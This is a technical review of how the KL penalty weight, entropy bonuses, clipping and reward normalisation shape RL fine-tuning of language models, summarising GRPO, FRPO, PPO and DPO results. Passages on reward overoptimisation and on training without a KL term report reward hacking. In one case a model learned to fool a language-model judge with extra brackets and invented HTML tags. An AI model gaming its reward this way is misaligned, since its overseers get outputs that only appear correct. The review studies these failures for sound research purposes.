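With groups of two, the division does not affect the balance, so the results differ from the tilted optimum only because of the direction of the KL. Very large groups add the effect of the division, which here always raises the success rate above that of groups of two.

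Vojnovic and Yun also prove lower bounds on the stationary probability of the better answer. It is at least 1 − β with groups of two and at least 1/(1 + β²) with very large groups, however rarely the reference gives that answer, as long as it sometimes does. At β = 0.04, then the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, these bounds are 96% and 99.8%. Vojnovic and Yun remark that at such values the result may mostly reflect the reward, with little influence from the reference.

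This also happens outside GRPO. With plain 0/1 rewards and a true reverse-KL penalty, β = 0.04 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^25, or about 72 billion. If the reference model answers a prompt correctly one time in a million, the odds after training would be about 72,000 to 1 in favour of a correct answer. Answering that prompt correctly every time adds 13.8 nats of KL, which at 0.04 per nat is a penalty of only 0.55, while the reward rises by almost 1.

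At these settings, the derived optimal policy would almost always solve any prompt that the reference model can sometimes solve. If a real model gets 60% of such prompts right, its success rate depends on how long it trained, the learning rate, and what the network can learn, rather than on a balance between reward and KL.

Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using β = 0.1 and groups of 16. Under his large-group theory, the odds of a correct answer on each solvable prompt should rise by a factor of at least e^20. After one pass through the training data, the average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. This isn't a clean test of the theory, because training never used the test questions and the theory predicts no progress where the reference model always fails. Still, the success rates approached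 their predicted values but didn't reach them, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors.

Mroueh's theory also implies that β may not determine a unique end point, even with unlimited training. He assumes a true reverse-KL penalty and has each round reach its optimum before the next round recomputes the standard deviation. The new odds of success are then the reference's odds times exp{1/[β√(p(1 − p))]}, where p is the previous round's success rate. With β = 1 and a reference success rate of 0.1, repeated rounds settle at a success rate of about 0.45. But a policy whose success rate is already very close to 1 would stay there, because the standard deviation is then so small that the KL penalty has almost no relative weight. He finds that a success rate of 1 is almost always a possible end point.

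### Putting KL in the reward before normalisation

GRPO normally keeps the KL penalty separate from the reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a related method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others. Lambert explains that RLOO instead adds up the KL over the whole response and subtracts it from the response's reward. If GRPO does the same, it divides the KL by the standard deviation too.

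Yao and colleagues argue that this gives the KL the wrong weight. Let s be the standard deviation of the combined score, which is the reward minus β times the response's summed log-ratio. In the large-group limit, the average gradient is

(1/s) ∇[p − β KL(π, ρ)]

In one analysis, GRPO's proper objective is 2 arcsin √p − β KL(π, ρ), where p is the success rate. The corresponding update divides the reward by s, the standard deviation of the scores, but not the KL term. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before dividing multiplies the KL gradient by an extra 1/s. When the KL term adds little to the spread of scores, this factor is about 2 at a success rate of 50% and 10 at 99%.

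Whether this is a mistake depends on the intended objective. For the original objective, p − β KL(π, ρ), the combined version balances the two terms correctly on each prompt because it divides both by the same number. However, s can become very small. When every response in a group is correct, the scores differ only in their KL terms, so β cancels in the division. The update is then about as strong at β = 0.001 as at β = 1, whereas ordinary GRPO gets no reward signal from such a group. The same thing happens near the tilted optimum, where the reward minus β times the log-ratio is almost equal for all responses. Dividing by their tiny spread amplifies small random differences into full-sized updates.

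The usual GRPO penalty has a different flaw. Each token in a response affects which tokens come later, and so affects the KL at those later positions. A penalty in the loss accounts only for a token's own KL. Yao and colleagues derive the missing term and build a method on it, FRPO (future-KL regularised policy optimisation). FRPO first normalises the original rewards as GRPO does. Then, for each token t, it subtracts

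β × Σ log[π(y_j)/ρ(y_j)], summed over token t and all later tokens j

Suppose an early token leads into a passage of 500 tokens that are each 0.1 nats likelier under the policy than under the reference. At β = 0.01, FRPO subtracts about 0.5 from that early token's normalised reward, which typically has magnitude around 1. A penalty in the loss would leave the passage out of the early token's update. FRPO still divides only the reward by the standard deviation, so its effective KL weight varies between prompts.

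Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems with groups of five. Putting KL in the reward before normalisation made all three collapse. The other methods had these pass@16 scores, in per cent, on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, and on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition:

| Model | Test | No KL | KL in the loss | FRPO |
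| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | OlympiadBench | 57.2 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| 1.7 billion | AIME 2025 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| 4 billion | OlympiadBench | 64.3 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| 4 billion | AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| 30 billion | OlympiadBench | 66.3 | 62.9 | 77.7 |
| 30 billion | AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

FRPO was clearly best for the largest model, where it beat KL in the loss on all six tests in both pass@16 and average accuracy. For the four-billion-parameter model, KL in the loss had higher average accuracy on all six. Yao and colleagues list β = 0.01 for FRPO but no β for the run with KL in the loss, so it's hard to know how much of the difference comes from the future-KL term and how much from the strength of the penalty. They estimated error by resampling the trained models' answers, which doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

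The collapse seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, who found that k1 in the reward worked best. Normalisation probably explains the difference. Their on-policy runs used the RLOO baseline with five responses per prompt, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their runs with stale samples used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the division. Without the division, the objective is the ordinary p − β KL(π, ρ), and subtracting the KL from the reward is correct. The proof by Yao and colleagues is consistent with this, since the distortion they describe disappears when the objective is linear in p.

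Both sets of results therefore fit the rule that KL can go in the reward if the code doesn't then divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Neither group tested this by switching the division on and off in otherwise identical runs. Longer responses could also have contributed to the collapse, since Yao and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and Shah and colleagues allowed only 1,024 in their on-policy runs. But k1 in the reward was stable in Shah and colleagues' arithmetic-puzzle runs, which allowed 4,096 tokens, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

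### Dropping the division

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how GRPO and two popular variants use the standard deviation of rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to training. DAPO also omits the KL penalty, so it has no β to interpret. The paper concludes that dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, while subtracting the mean does not.

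Subtracting the mean does shrink the reward gradient slightly, because each response's own reward is part of the group mean. Vojnovic and Yun show that this multiplies the gradient by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. Without division by the standard deviation, β therefore acts like 1.14β in groups of eight. The factor is the same for every prompt and at every stage of training, so a developer can easily correct for it. RLOO avoids it by leaving each response out of its own baseline.

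Dropping GRPO's division by the reward standard deviation makes the same β a stronger KL penalty relative to the reward. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, in groups with a single correct answer, this shrinks the normalised rewards by a factor of nearly 3 for groups of eight and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128. Averaged over all the groups of eight that a prompt might produce, the reward gradient shrinks by a factor of 2.1 at a success rate of 50% and 3.0 at 99%. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO at the same β therefore also compares two strengths of KL penalty.

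*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards as a way to adapt each prompt's step size to the local curvature of the objective. A standard deviation computed over all prompts would not adapt in this way. This may be a good reason to divide, but a step size would scale the whole update, including the KL gradient. GRPO's division scales only the reward part, so it also changes the balance between reward and KL that β is supposed to set. A single standard deviation for all prompts would give them the same effective KL weight at any one time, though that weight would still change as the spread of rewards changed.

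The choice may make little difference to accuracy over short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dropping both the division and GRPO's adjustment for response length gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% with two seeds, compared with 52.6% for one standard run. These differences are about as large as the gap between the two seeds.

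But the division can change where a model ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for giving varied answers, under which the policy should settle on a mixture of two answers. With groups of four, the policy was predicted to settle at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained with the division ended at 0.695. Each response's reward in this experiment depended on the others in its group, so the size of the shift doesn't apply to ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

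## Whether the KL weight determines how far a model moves

Even with a fixed reward scale and an exact KL gradient, three quantities are easy to confuse: β, the weight on the KL penalty; the KL budget, an upper limit on KL; and the achieved KL, measured between the trained policy and the reference when training stops. At the exact optimum, any one of them determines the other two, as long as the budget binds. This does not hold in real training. In the two-response example, stopping at a success rate of 0.9 with β = 0.1 gives an achieved KL of 1.76 nats, although the optimum for that β has 2.30. A KL budget of 1.76 nats would select the same policy as stopping there.

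### The early-stopping result

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports an early OpenAI experiment on this question, which trained GPT-3-series models in the same setting as InstructGPT. Because human labels are expensive, a six-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and its scores were the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. A policy was then trained with PPO on the scores of one of the smaller models, the proxy reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

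"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested the KL penalty with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, varying only the penalty's weight. The runs all followed the same curve of gold reward against achieved KL. A larger weight made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, much as stopping an unpenalised run early would have.

β did affect how far the policy moved, since KL levelled off in the runs with higher penalties. But it did not change the gold reward at a given KL, so a developer who cared only about gold reward could have dropped the penalty and stopped training at the right moment.

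Runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward at the same KL than runs without one, which in theory is the purpose of the penalty. But their gold reward was no higher, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

A penalised run and a stopped run can produce different models even when their KL and gold reward are equal. The wider gap between proxy and gold reward shows that the two policies differed, because policies with different average proxy rewards must give different responses. This matters if training with a KL penalty is supposed to condition the original model, as in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, because whether it has done so depends on the whole distribution over responses, which cannot be inferred from an average score.

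Gao and colleagues warned that the early-stopping result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings. They also did not know why PPO's built-in restraint on each step seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

### Same optimum, different result

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares reference resets with a falling β and finds that achieved KL is not always enough to predict gold reward, even within one training method. The early-stopping result therefore does not hold generally. As in Song and Zhu's experiments, k rounds with resets, each run to convergence, have the same optimum as a single run against the original reference with weight β/k.

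The main test used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts. The algorithm was Dr. GRPO with one update per batch, so neither division by the standard deviation nor stale samples could distort β. An eight-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores and labelled about 278,000 pairs for training the proxy. The test compared three procedures:

- a fixed β, with six values tried between 0.03 and 0.08
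- a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/k in round k
- a constant β with a reset every 200 steps.

The schedule did better than a fixed β, and the resets did better than the schedule. The proxy reward followed the theory fairly well. Five rounds with resets at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as a run without resets at β = 0.06, and the two runs had similar proxy rewards at step 1,200. But the gold reward was much higher with resets. According to the gold model, 78.1% of the summaries produced with resets beat a reference summary, compared with 62.2% for the best fixed β. Resets also helped two of the other three models, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did about equally well either way (82.0% and 82.5%).

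The study's explanation is that long rounds let the policy settle where small changes to its parameters barely alter the reward, and that the proxy is more accurate in such flat regions. In one run, the gradient, the sensitivity to small changes and the proxy's error all fell late in each round. This is only a correlation, but the explanation is more plausible because penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, also gave good results.

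The comparison is flawed because the code put the KL term in the loss, where the usual k3 estimator follows the gradient of forward KL, and forward-KL optima do not combine across rounds in the same way. In the two-response example, two rounds at β = 1 would end with a probability of 0.56 for the good response, while one round at β = 0.5 would end at 0.59. This difference seems too small to explain a gap of 16 percentage points in win rate. More likely, the result depends on the route training takes, which β does not describe.

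### The best reward at each KL

How much reward could a policy have earned for the KL it used? Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the answer from the tilted optimum. Its logarithm is

log[π_β(y)/ρ(y)] = r(y)/β − log Z

Averaging both sides over the optimum's responses gives the reverse KL on the left. Averaging over the reference's responses gives minus the forward KL. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes log Z, and multiplying by β leaves

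gain in mean reward = β [KL(π_β, ρ) + KL(ρ, π_β)]

At β = 0.5 in the two-response example, the two divergences are 0.41 and 0.29. The gain in success rate is β times their sum, or 0.35, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.45. Song and Zhu recovered their effective KL weight from a more general form of this identity.

Earlier work described the gain as growing with the square root of reverse KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recover that rule exactly when rewards follow a normal distribution, where the two divergences are equal.

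Although nobody has the optimum's probabilities before training, responses from the reference are enough to estimate everything in the identity. If we draw n responses from the reference and weight each by exp(r/β), the weighted average of their rewards estimates the optimum's mean reward. That average divided by β, minus the logarithm of the mean weight, estimates the reverse KL.

Suppose one of ten sampled responses has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. At β = 0.5, the rewarded response has weight 7.39 and the others each have weight 1. The weighted average reward is 7.39/16.39 = 0.45, and the KL is 0.45/0.5 − log 1.64 = 0.41 nats, as before. Repeating the calculation for many values of β requires no training and gives a frontier, the highest mean reward possible at each KL.

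Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per prompt and compared the frontier with four methods. One was best-of-N, which samples N responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. It has no KL weight, and N alone determines how far it moves. The safety task used a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The other task was summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives the largest gain in reward within the frontier's KL range, with the share of the estimated limit in brackets:

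| Method | Safety | Summarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.187 (48%) |
| DPO | 1.690 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

These are the best results from a sweep of training settings. The table leaves out two PPO summarisation runs, with gains of 0.212 and 0.214, that Monteiro Paes and colleagues set aside as too noisy. PPO, GRPO and DPO were below the frontier at every KL tested. DPO trains on preference pairs rather than the reward model's scores, so differences between the two may explain part of its shortfall.

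Best-of-N scores almost perfectly at the far end of the frontier partly because of how the frontier is estimated. As β shrinks, the estimator puts nearly all its weight on the best of the 10,000 samples, which is the sample best-of-10,000 returns. For the same reason, the estimated KL cannot exceed log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the frontier for the safety task ends at 9.14. The true frontier may be higher there, so the trained methods may fall short by more than the table shows. The agreement at smaller KL is more informative because the estimator averages over many samples there.

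Each point on the frontier is the tilted optimum for some β, and no other policy reaches that point. A policy below the frontier is therefore not the tilted optimum for any β. One can still fit an effective KL weight to it, but that weight describes the policy only approximately, and more careful measurement would not make it exact.

In the sweeps, β also had part of its intended effect. In the GRPO runs on summarisation with eight responses per prompt and the same learning rate, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.07 increased the best gain within the KL range from 0.225 to 0.282. A higher β gave more reward per nat, as Gao and colleagues had found for their proxy. These runs used the same reward model for training and measurement, so they don't show whether people would have preferred the results.

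### When the reward is wrong

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also work out what happens when the proxy differs from the gold reward. Let e(y) be the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The optimum for the proxy is then the optimum for the gold reward, tilted a second time by the error:

π_proxy(y) ∝ π_gold(y) exp(e(y)/β)

Overrating one response by 0.5 multiplies its odds against a correctly rated one by 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

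Add a third response to the usual example. The reference gives it a probability of 0.001, its gold reward is 0, and the proxy wrongly scores it 1.5. The good response still has a probability of 0.1 and both rewards equal to 1. Mean gold reward at the optimum is then:

| β | Trained on gold reward | Trained on proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.40 |
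| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

This reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. In this situation, a run at β = 0.05 that stops well short of the optimum defined by β could end with a much better policy than one that converges.

The error multiplies the odds of the overrated response by a factor that grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. The loss of gold reward levels off once the policy nearly always gives that response, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that the loss grows exponentially too.

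Averaging n reward models provably helps if their errors cancel on average, and the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share. Even for independent errors, the guarantee contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β, where β is the KL weight and rewards lie between −B and B. This is about five billion when B = 1 and β = 0.1, so the guarantee is of little use at ordinary weights.

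Collecting more comparisons does not always remove the error either. If people compare refusals only with refusals and helpful answers only with helpful answers, a reward model can overrate one whole group by any amount without raising its training loss.

### Learning rate, steps, clipping and controllers

Most of the settings that limit how far a model moves do not appear in the derivation of the KL weight β. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run would roughly quadruple its KL.

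The learning rate can even reverse the apparent effect of β. In the DPO runs by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on the safety task, with a batch size of 128, the best gains within the KL range were:

| Learning rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000001 | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| 0.0000005 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 0.000001 | 0.52 | 1.36 |

The smaller β did better at the lowest learning rate and worse at the other two. On summarisation, raising the learning rate tenfold roughly doubled or tripled the gain, while changing β tenfold altered it by less than half. These figures measure reward within a KL range, not KL itself. DPO's β also acts as a step size, which adds to its interaction with the learning rate.

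A model can still move far under clipping. At a clip range of 0.2, a token whose probability rises by the full 20% in every batch becomes ten times as likely after 13 batches and a thousand times as likely after 38. If every token in a 100-token response rose by the full 20% in a single batch, the response would become about 80 million times as likely.

Clipping does not enforce even the 20% limit. It removes a token's gradient only after the ratio has passed the limit, so one large step can overshoot. Updates for other tokens change the same network weights and can push that token's ratio further. Clipping alone is therefore not a trust region, which is a guaranteed limit on how far each update moves the policy.

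Resetting the reference model to the current policy makes the KL penalty measure distance from that policy instead of from the original model. The logged KL starts again from zero, although the policy is as far from the original model as before. Gao and colleagues suggest treating the square root of KL as the quantity that adds up across rounds. On that assumption, five rounds of 1 nat each would leave the policy about 25 nats from the original, because the square roots sum to 5.

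A controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues built adjusts β during training to keep the KL roughly at a target. It changes β by at most 2% per step, so a tenfold increase takes at least 117 steps, and a policy that moves quickly can overshoot the target in the meantime. If the controller works from the batch average, the KL on individual prompts can also exceed the target. If training never reaches the target the developer chose, the controller keeps lowering β until there is hardly any penalty left.

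### Training without a KL term

Many recent recipes set the KL weight β to zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples, while Kimi K2, from the same year, kept the KL penalty. Dropping the penalty lets the policy move further from the base model and avoids running the reference model on every response.

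When the KL weight β is 0, every policy that gives only top-scoring responses is optimal, so the theory no longer determines a single policy. In practice, the achieved KL is still finite, and it depends on the starting model, learning rate, number of steps and clipping.

Whether this is safe for quality depends heavily on the reward. The same study trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems, with either a rule-based check of the answer or a score from a small language model that had seen the correct answer. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. Test accuracy was:

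| Source of correctness reward | Model size | β = 0 | β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With a reliable check, the KL penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference. With a judge that the model could fool, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after training without the penalty. Training without the penalty taught a model to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model's results come from single runs, and the study did not tune the KL weight β for these tasks. Penalising the size of the gradient instead, with β = 0, gave 67.8% accuracy with the same judge, so a KL penalty is not the only protection.

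A reward can also be unreliable because it fails to credit good behaviour. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate websites and phone apps from screenshots. Several actions may be right at each step, but the training data contain only one demonstrated action, and the reward treats every other action as a failure. A model's score on matching the demonstrations may therefore be a poor measure of whether it can complete tasks. Yang and colleagues report that KL regularisation was critical for making this offline score a better predictor of success in live use.

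Their theory explains why restraint could help. Suppose the reverse KL is at most ε in every state, where a state includes the task and the screen. Then the policy shifts an average probability of at most √(ε/2) to valid actions other than the demonstrated one, plus the probability the reference already gave to any action other than the demonstrated one. For ε = 0.01, the first term is about 7 percentage points.

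A second bound limits how much more often some states occur under the policy than in the data, but it is far too loose to use. For 10-step tasks, the same ε and a rarest state that makes up 1/40,000 of the data, it allows the ratio of the two frequencies to grow by about 57,000.

Both bounds assume that the KL divergence stays within a limit ε in every state, but the training used a KL penalty, with β = 0.005 for one model and 0.001 for the others, which doesn't guarantee any particular ε. If only the demonstrated action earned a reward, Vojnovic and Yun's results for GRPO imply that the optimum at weights this small would take that action more than 99% of the time in any state where the reference sometimes takes it. If the penalty helped, it probably did so by restraining runs that had not converged, or by preserving the reference's relative probabilities for responses with equal rewards.

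## Temperature and entropy coefficients

The KL weight β is one of four settings that control how random a model's answers are. People call several of them "temperature", but they act at different stages:

| Setting | When it acts | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL weight, β | In the training objective | How strongly reward reshapes the reference's distribution over whole responses |
| Entropy coefficient, α | In the training objective | How much the policy gains from being random, whatever the reference would do |
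| Rollout temperature | When the policy writes training responses | Which responses training learns from |
| Decoding temperature | When people use the finished model | How sharp each next-token distribution is, with the weights left alone |

A developer can change any one of these without changing the others. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) sampled training responses at temperature 1 and tested the finished models at 0.6. When the temperature changes after training, a KL measured during training does not describe the distribution users get. Suppose a policy and its reference both give two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the KL between them is zero. Decoding the policy at temperature 0.5 changes its probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06. Its KL from the reference is then 0.08 nats at that position, or 8 nats over 100 such positions.

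The rollout temperature can also distort the measured KL. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference gives each 0.5, so the true KL is 0.19 nats. If the code samples at temperature 0.5 but computes log-ratios from the unmodified probabilities, the average log-ratio is 0.39 nats. The code can avoid this mismatch by also applying the temperature when it computes probabilities, but then it trains the sharpened policy, which users get only if they decode at the same temperature.

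### Token temperature and response temperature

β acts on whole responses, because the reward in the tilted optimum belongs to a whole response. Decoding temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. A leads to two equally likely endings and B to only one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 means squaring probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, and the result depends on whether this happens at each token or once for the whole response:

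| Response | Original | Each token at 0.5 | Whole response at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first ending | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| A, second ending | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

B's response is the most likely of the three before sharpening. Sharpening whole responses makes it even more likely, but sharpening each token makes it the least likely. This is because token-level sharpening raises the probability of A, the more likely first token, and doesn't account for the later split of A's probability between two endings.

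Even applying the temperature to whole responses would not be equivalent to lowering β, because it sharpens the reference along with the reward. At temperature T, the tilted optimum becomes proportional to ρ(y)^(1/T) exp[r(y)/(βT)]. If two correct answers with equal reward have odds of 100 to 1, halving β does not change those odds, but halving the response-level temperature from 1 raises them to 10,000 to 1.

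### Combining an entropy bonus with a KL penalty

The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), is the average surprisal of responses sampled from it. It is zero when the policy always gives the same response. An entropy bonus adds αH(π) to the objective.

A KL penalty already contains such a bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity

−KL(π, ρ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log ρ(y)

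A KL weight of β therefore rewards entropy with coefficient β, and also rewards responses that the reference finds likely. With a separate entropy bonus as well, the optimum is

π(y) = ρ(y)^(β/(α+β)) exp[r(y)/(α + β)] / Z

*FERPO* (2026) derives this form for a KL penalty measured from the policy that generated the batch. The temperature applied to the reward is α + β, so it is 0.02 when both coefficients are 0.01. The exponent on ρ, which is then one half, also flattens the reference, so odds of 100 to 1 between two equally good answers become 10 to 1. A KL penalty alone would leave those odds at 100 to 1 for any β.

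### Why entropy bonuses do less for language models

An entropy bonus is supposed to keep a policy trying unlikely actions, in case some of them turn out to be better. It has long worked well in robotics and games. Shen supports part of this reasoning by proving that the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. A policy with almost no entropy therefore gets almost no gradient from the reward, even if many of its answers are wrong.

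But the bonus also pulls the policy towards choosing every token equally often. Shen bounds how far a policy trained with the bonus can fall short of the best possible reward on a prompt:

shortfall ≤ ε²/(2αC) + α log(1/f)

Here ε is the size of the gradient that remains when training stops, C depends on how well the policy explores the good responses, and f is the share of all possible token strings that are optimal. (Shen writes the same term using the vocabulary size and the response length.) The first term shrinks as α grows, which is the promised benefit. The second term grows with α and is larger when optimal strings are rarer.

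For a language model, f is tiny. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, α = 0.002, and a prompt whose only correct response is 44 tokens long, the second term is 1.01. This is more than the entire reward for a correct answer, so the bound guarantees nothing. If that response earns a reward of 1 and every other 44-token string earns 0, the exact optimal policy gives the correct response about 0.1% of the time and a random wrong string otherwise. An entropy bonus of this size is presumably tolerable only because training starts from a pretrained model and stops long before it reaches that optimum.

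Shen tested an entropy bonus in a simulated task with 100,000 possible actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but gave no benefit when five or fewer were.

A fixed entropy coefficient also did not reliably control entropy in real training. When Shen ran GRPO with a constant coefficient, entropy was stable at first but swung widely after about step 200, while test scores stopped improving.

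Shen's remedy, AEnt, has two parts. It computes entropy over only the likelier tokens at each position, and it adjusts α during training. When entropy falls below a chosen range α rises, and when entropy goes above the range α falls. In one setting the range was 0.15 to 0.24, and α started at 0.002 and could move between 0.0006 and 0.009. Averaging Shen's scores over six sets of mathematics problems gives:

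| Model (1.5 billion parameters) | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with fixed bonus | AEnt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 31.7% | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 50.3% | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |

The gains are small, and Shen chose each method's best checkpoint by its test score. The gains may also not come from the adjustable coefficient. In a separate comparison, AEnt scored about the same with a constant α, though adjusting α prevented a surge in entropy and kept responses shorter. The restriction to likelier tokens is therefore the more probable source of the gains, but Shen's bound doesn't explain its effect well. One setting dropped the least likely third of the vocabulary, which reduces the logarithm of the vocabulary size by only 3 or 4%.

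How sensitive training is to α depends on the metric. According to Shen, a 2025 study by Cui and colleagues found that validation accuracy on some mathematics tasks did not change with the size of the bonus. Entropy is much more sensitive. Jin, Gao and colleagues describe the coefficient as hard to choose in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), because a large value makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect.

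Jin and colleagues used a controller that raises α by a fixed step whenever entropy is below its level before training, and lowers α otherwise. Entropy dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of a run with no entropy bonus, whose entropy had collapsed, so a model can improve without becoming less random. When a controller adjusts α, its final value is a result of training, as is the final β under a KL controller.

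### How the clip range changes entropy

The clip range is meant to limit the size of each policy update, but it also raises or lowers entropy. Its lower limit applies to tokens that training is making less likely, and its upper limit applies to tokens that training is making more likely.

Both limits tend to affect rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never become 20% more likely, but one with a probability of 0.01 easily can. The upper limit therefore restricts how much training can raise the probability of rare tokens, which lowers entropy, while the lower limit stops training from suppressing them further, which raises entropy.

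Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this holds. They first derive the change in entropy after one small update, which splits into a part from the reward and a part from each limit. They then make the rewards random, with positive and negative values equally likely and unrelated to the response. The reward part disappears, and any remaining change comes from clipping. For one of the two update rules they study, natural policy gradient, the lower limit contributes an amount proportional to

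P(clipped) × {average of −log π over clipped tokens − H}

where π is a token's probability and H is the entropy at that position. The upper limit contributes an expression of the same form with a minus sign. The two limits therefore have the claimed effects when the tokens they clip are rarer than the policy's typical token. If every token were equally likely, the expression would be zero. Park and colleagues argue that pretrained language models meet the condition because a few tokens hold most of the probability at each position. Their analysis gives each context its own parameters and ignores the Adam optimiser, so it can predict a direction but not an amount.

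In experiments by Park and colleagues, training on random rewards lowered entropy across a range of model families. This affects how other results should be interpreted, because a model can become more deterministic, and sometimes score higher, even when its rewards contain no information. On real mathematics tasks, they prevented entropy collapse and improved pass@k by changing only the clip range.

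Jin and colleagues varied the limits when training the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO. The first column gives the token-probability ratios that each run allowed:

| Ratios allowed | What happened to entropy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.80 to 1.20 (default) | Collapsed |
| 0.80 to 1.28 | Rose |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | Collapsed furthest |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | Fell less than with the default |
| No clipping | Fell less than in any other run where it fell |

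All of these results have the predicted sign. Removing both limits left more entropy than the default, so the upper limit evidently had the stronger effect when both were set to 20%. The unclipped run also had the second-highest average accuracy of the five, on both mathematics and other tasks. Jin and colleagues conclude that training can be stable without clipping when there are few updates per batch.

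The number of updates per batch changes how much the clip range matters. On the first update every ratio is 1, so there is nothing to clip. When Jin and colleagues tried one, two and four updates, more updates made entropy fall faster with the default limits and rise faster with the upper limit at 1.28. Extra updates also increased the training reward, but average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than one percentage point, and pass@64 fell.

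A fall in entropy during training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that α or β was too low. Entropy is also an unreliable sign of quality. Across Jin and colleagues' runs, its rank correlation with average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding test, 0.63 on an instruction-following test, and close to zero on most of the mathematics tests.

### What β can do for diversity

In the tilted optimum, equally rewarded responses keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a correct answer that the reference rarely gives any more likely relative to other correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the same is true of a forward-KL penalty.

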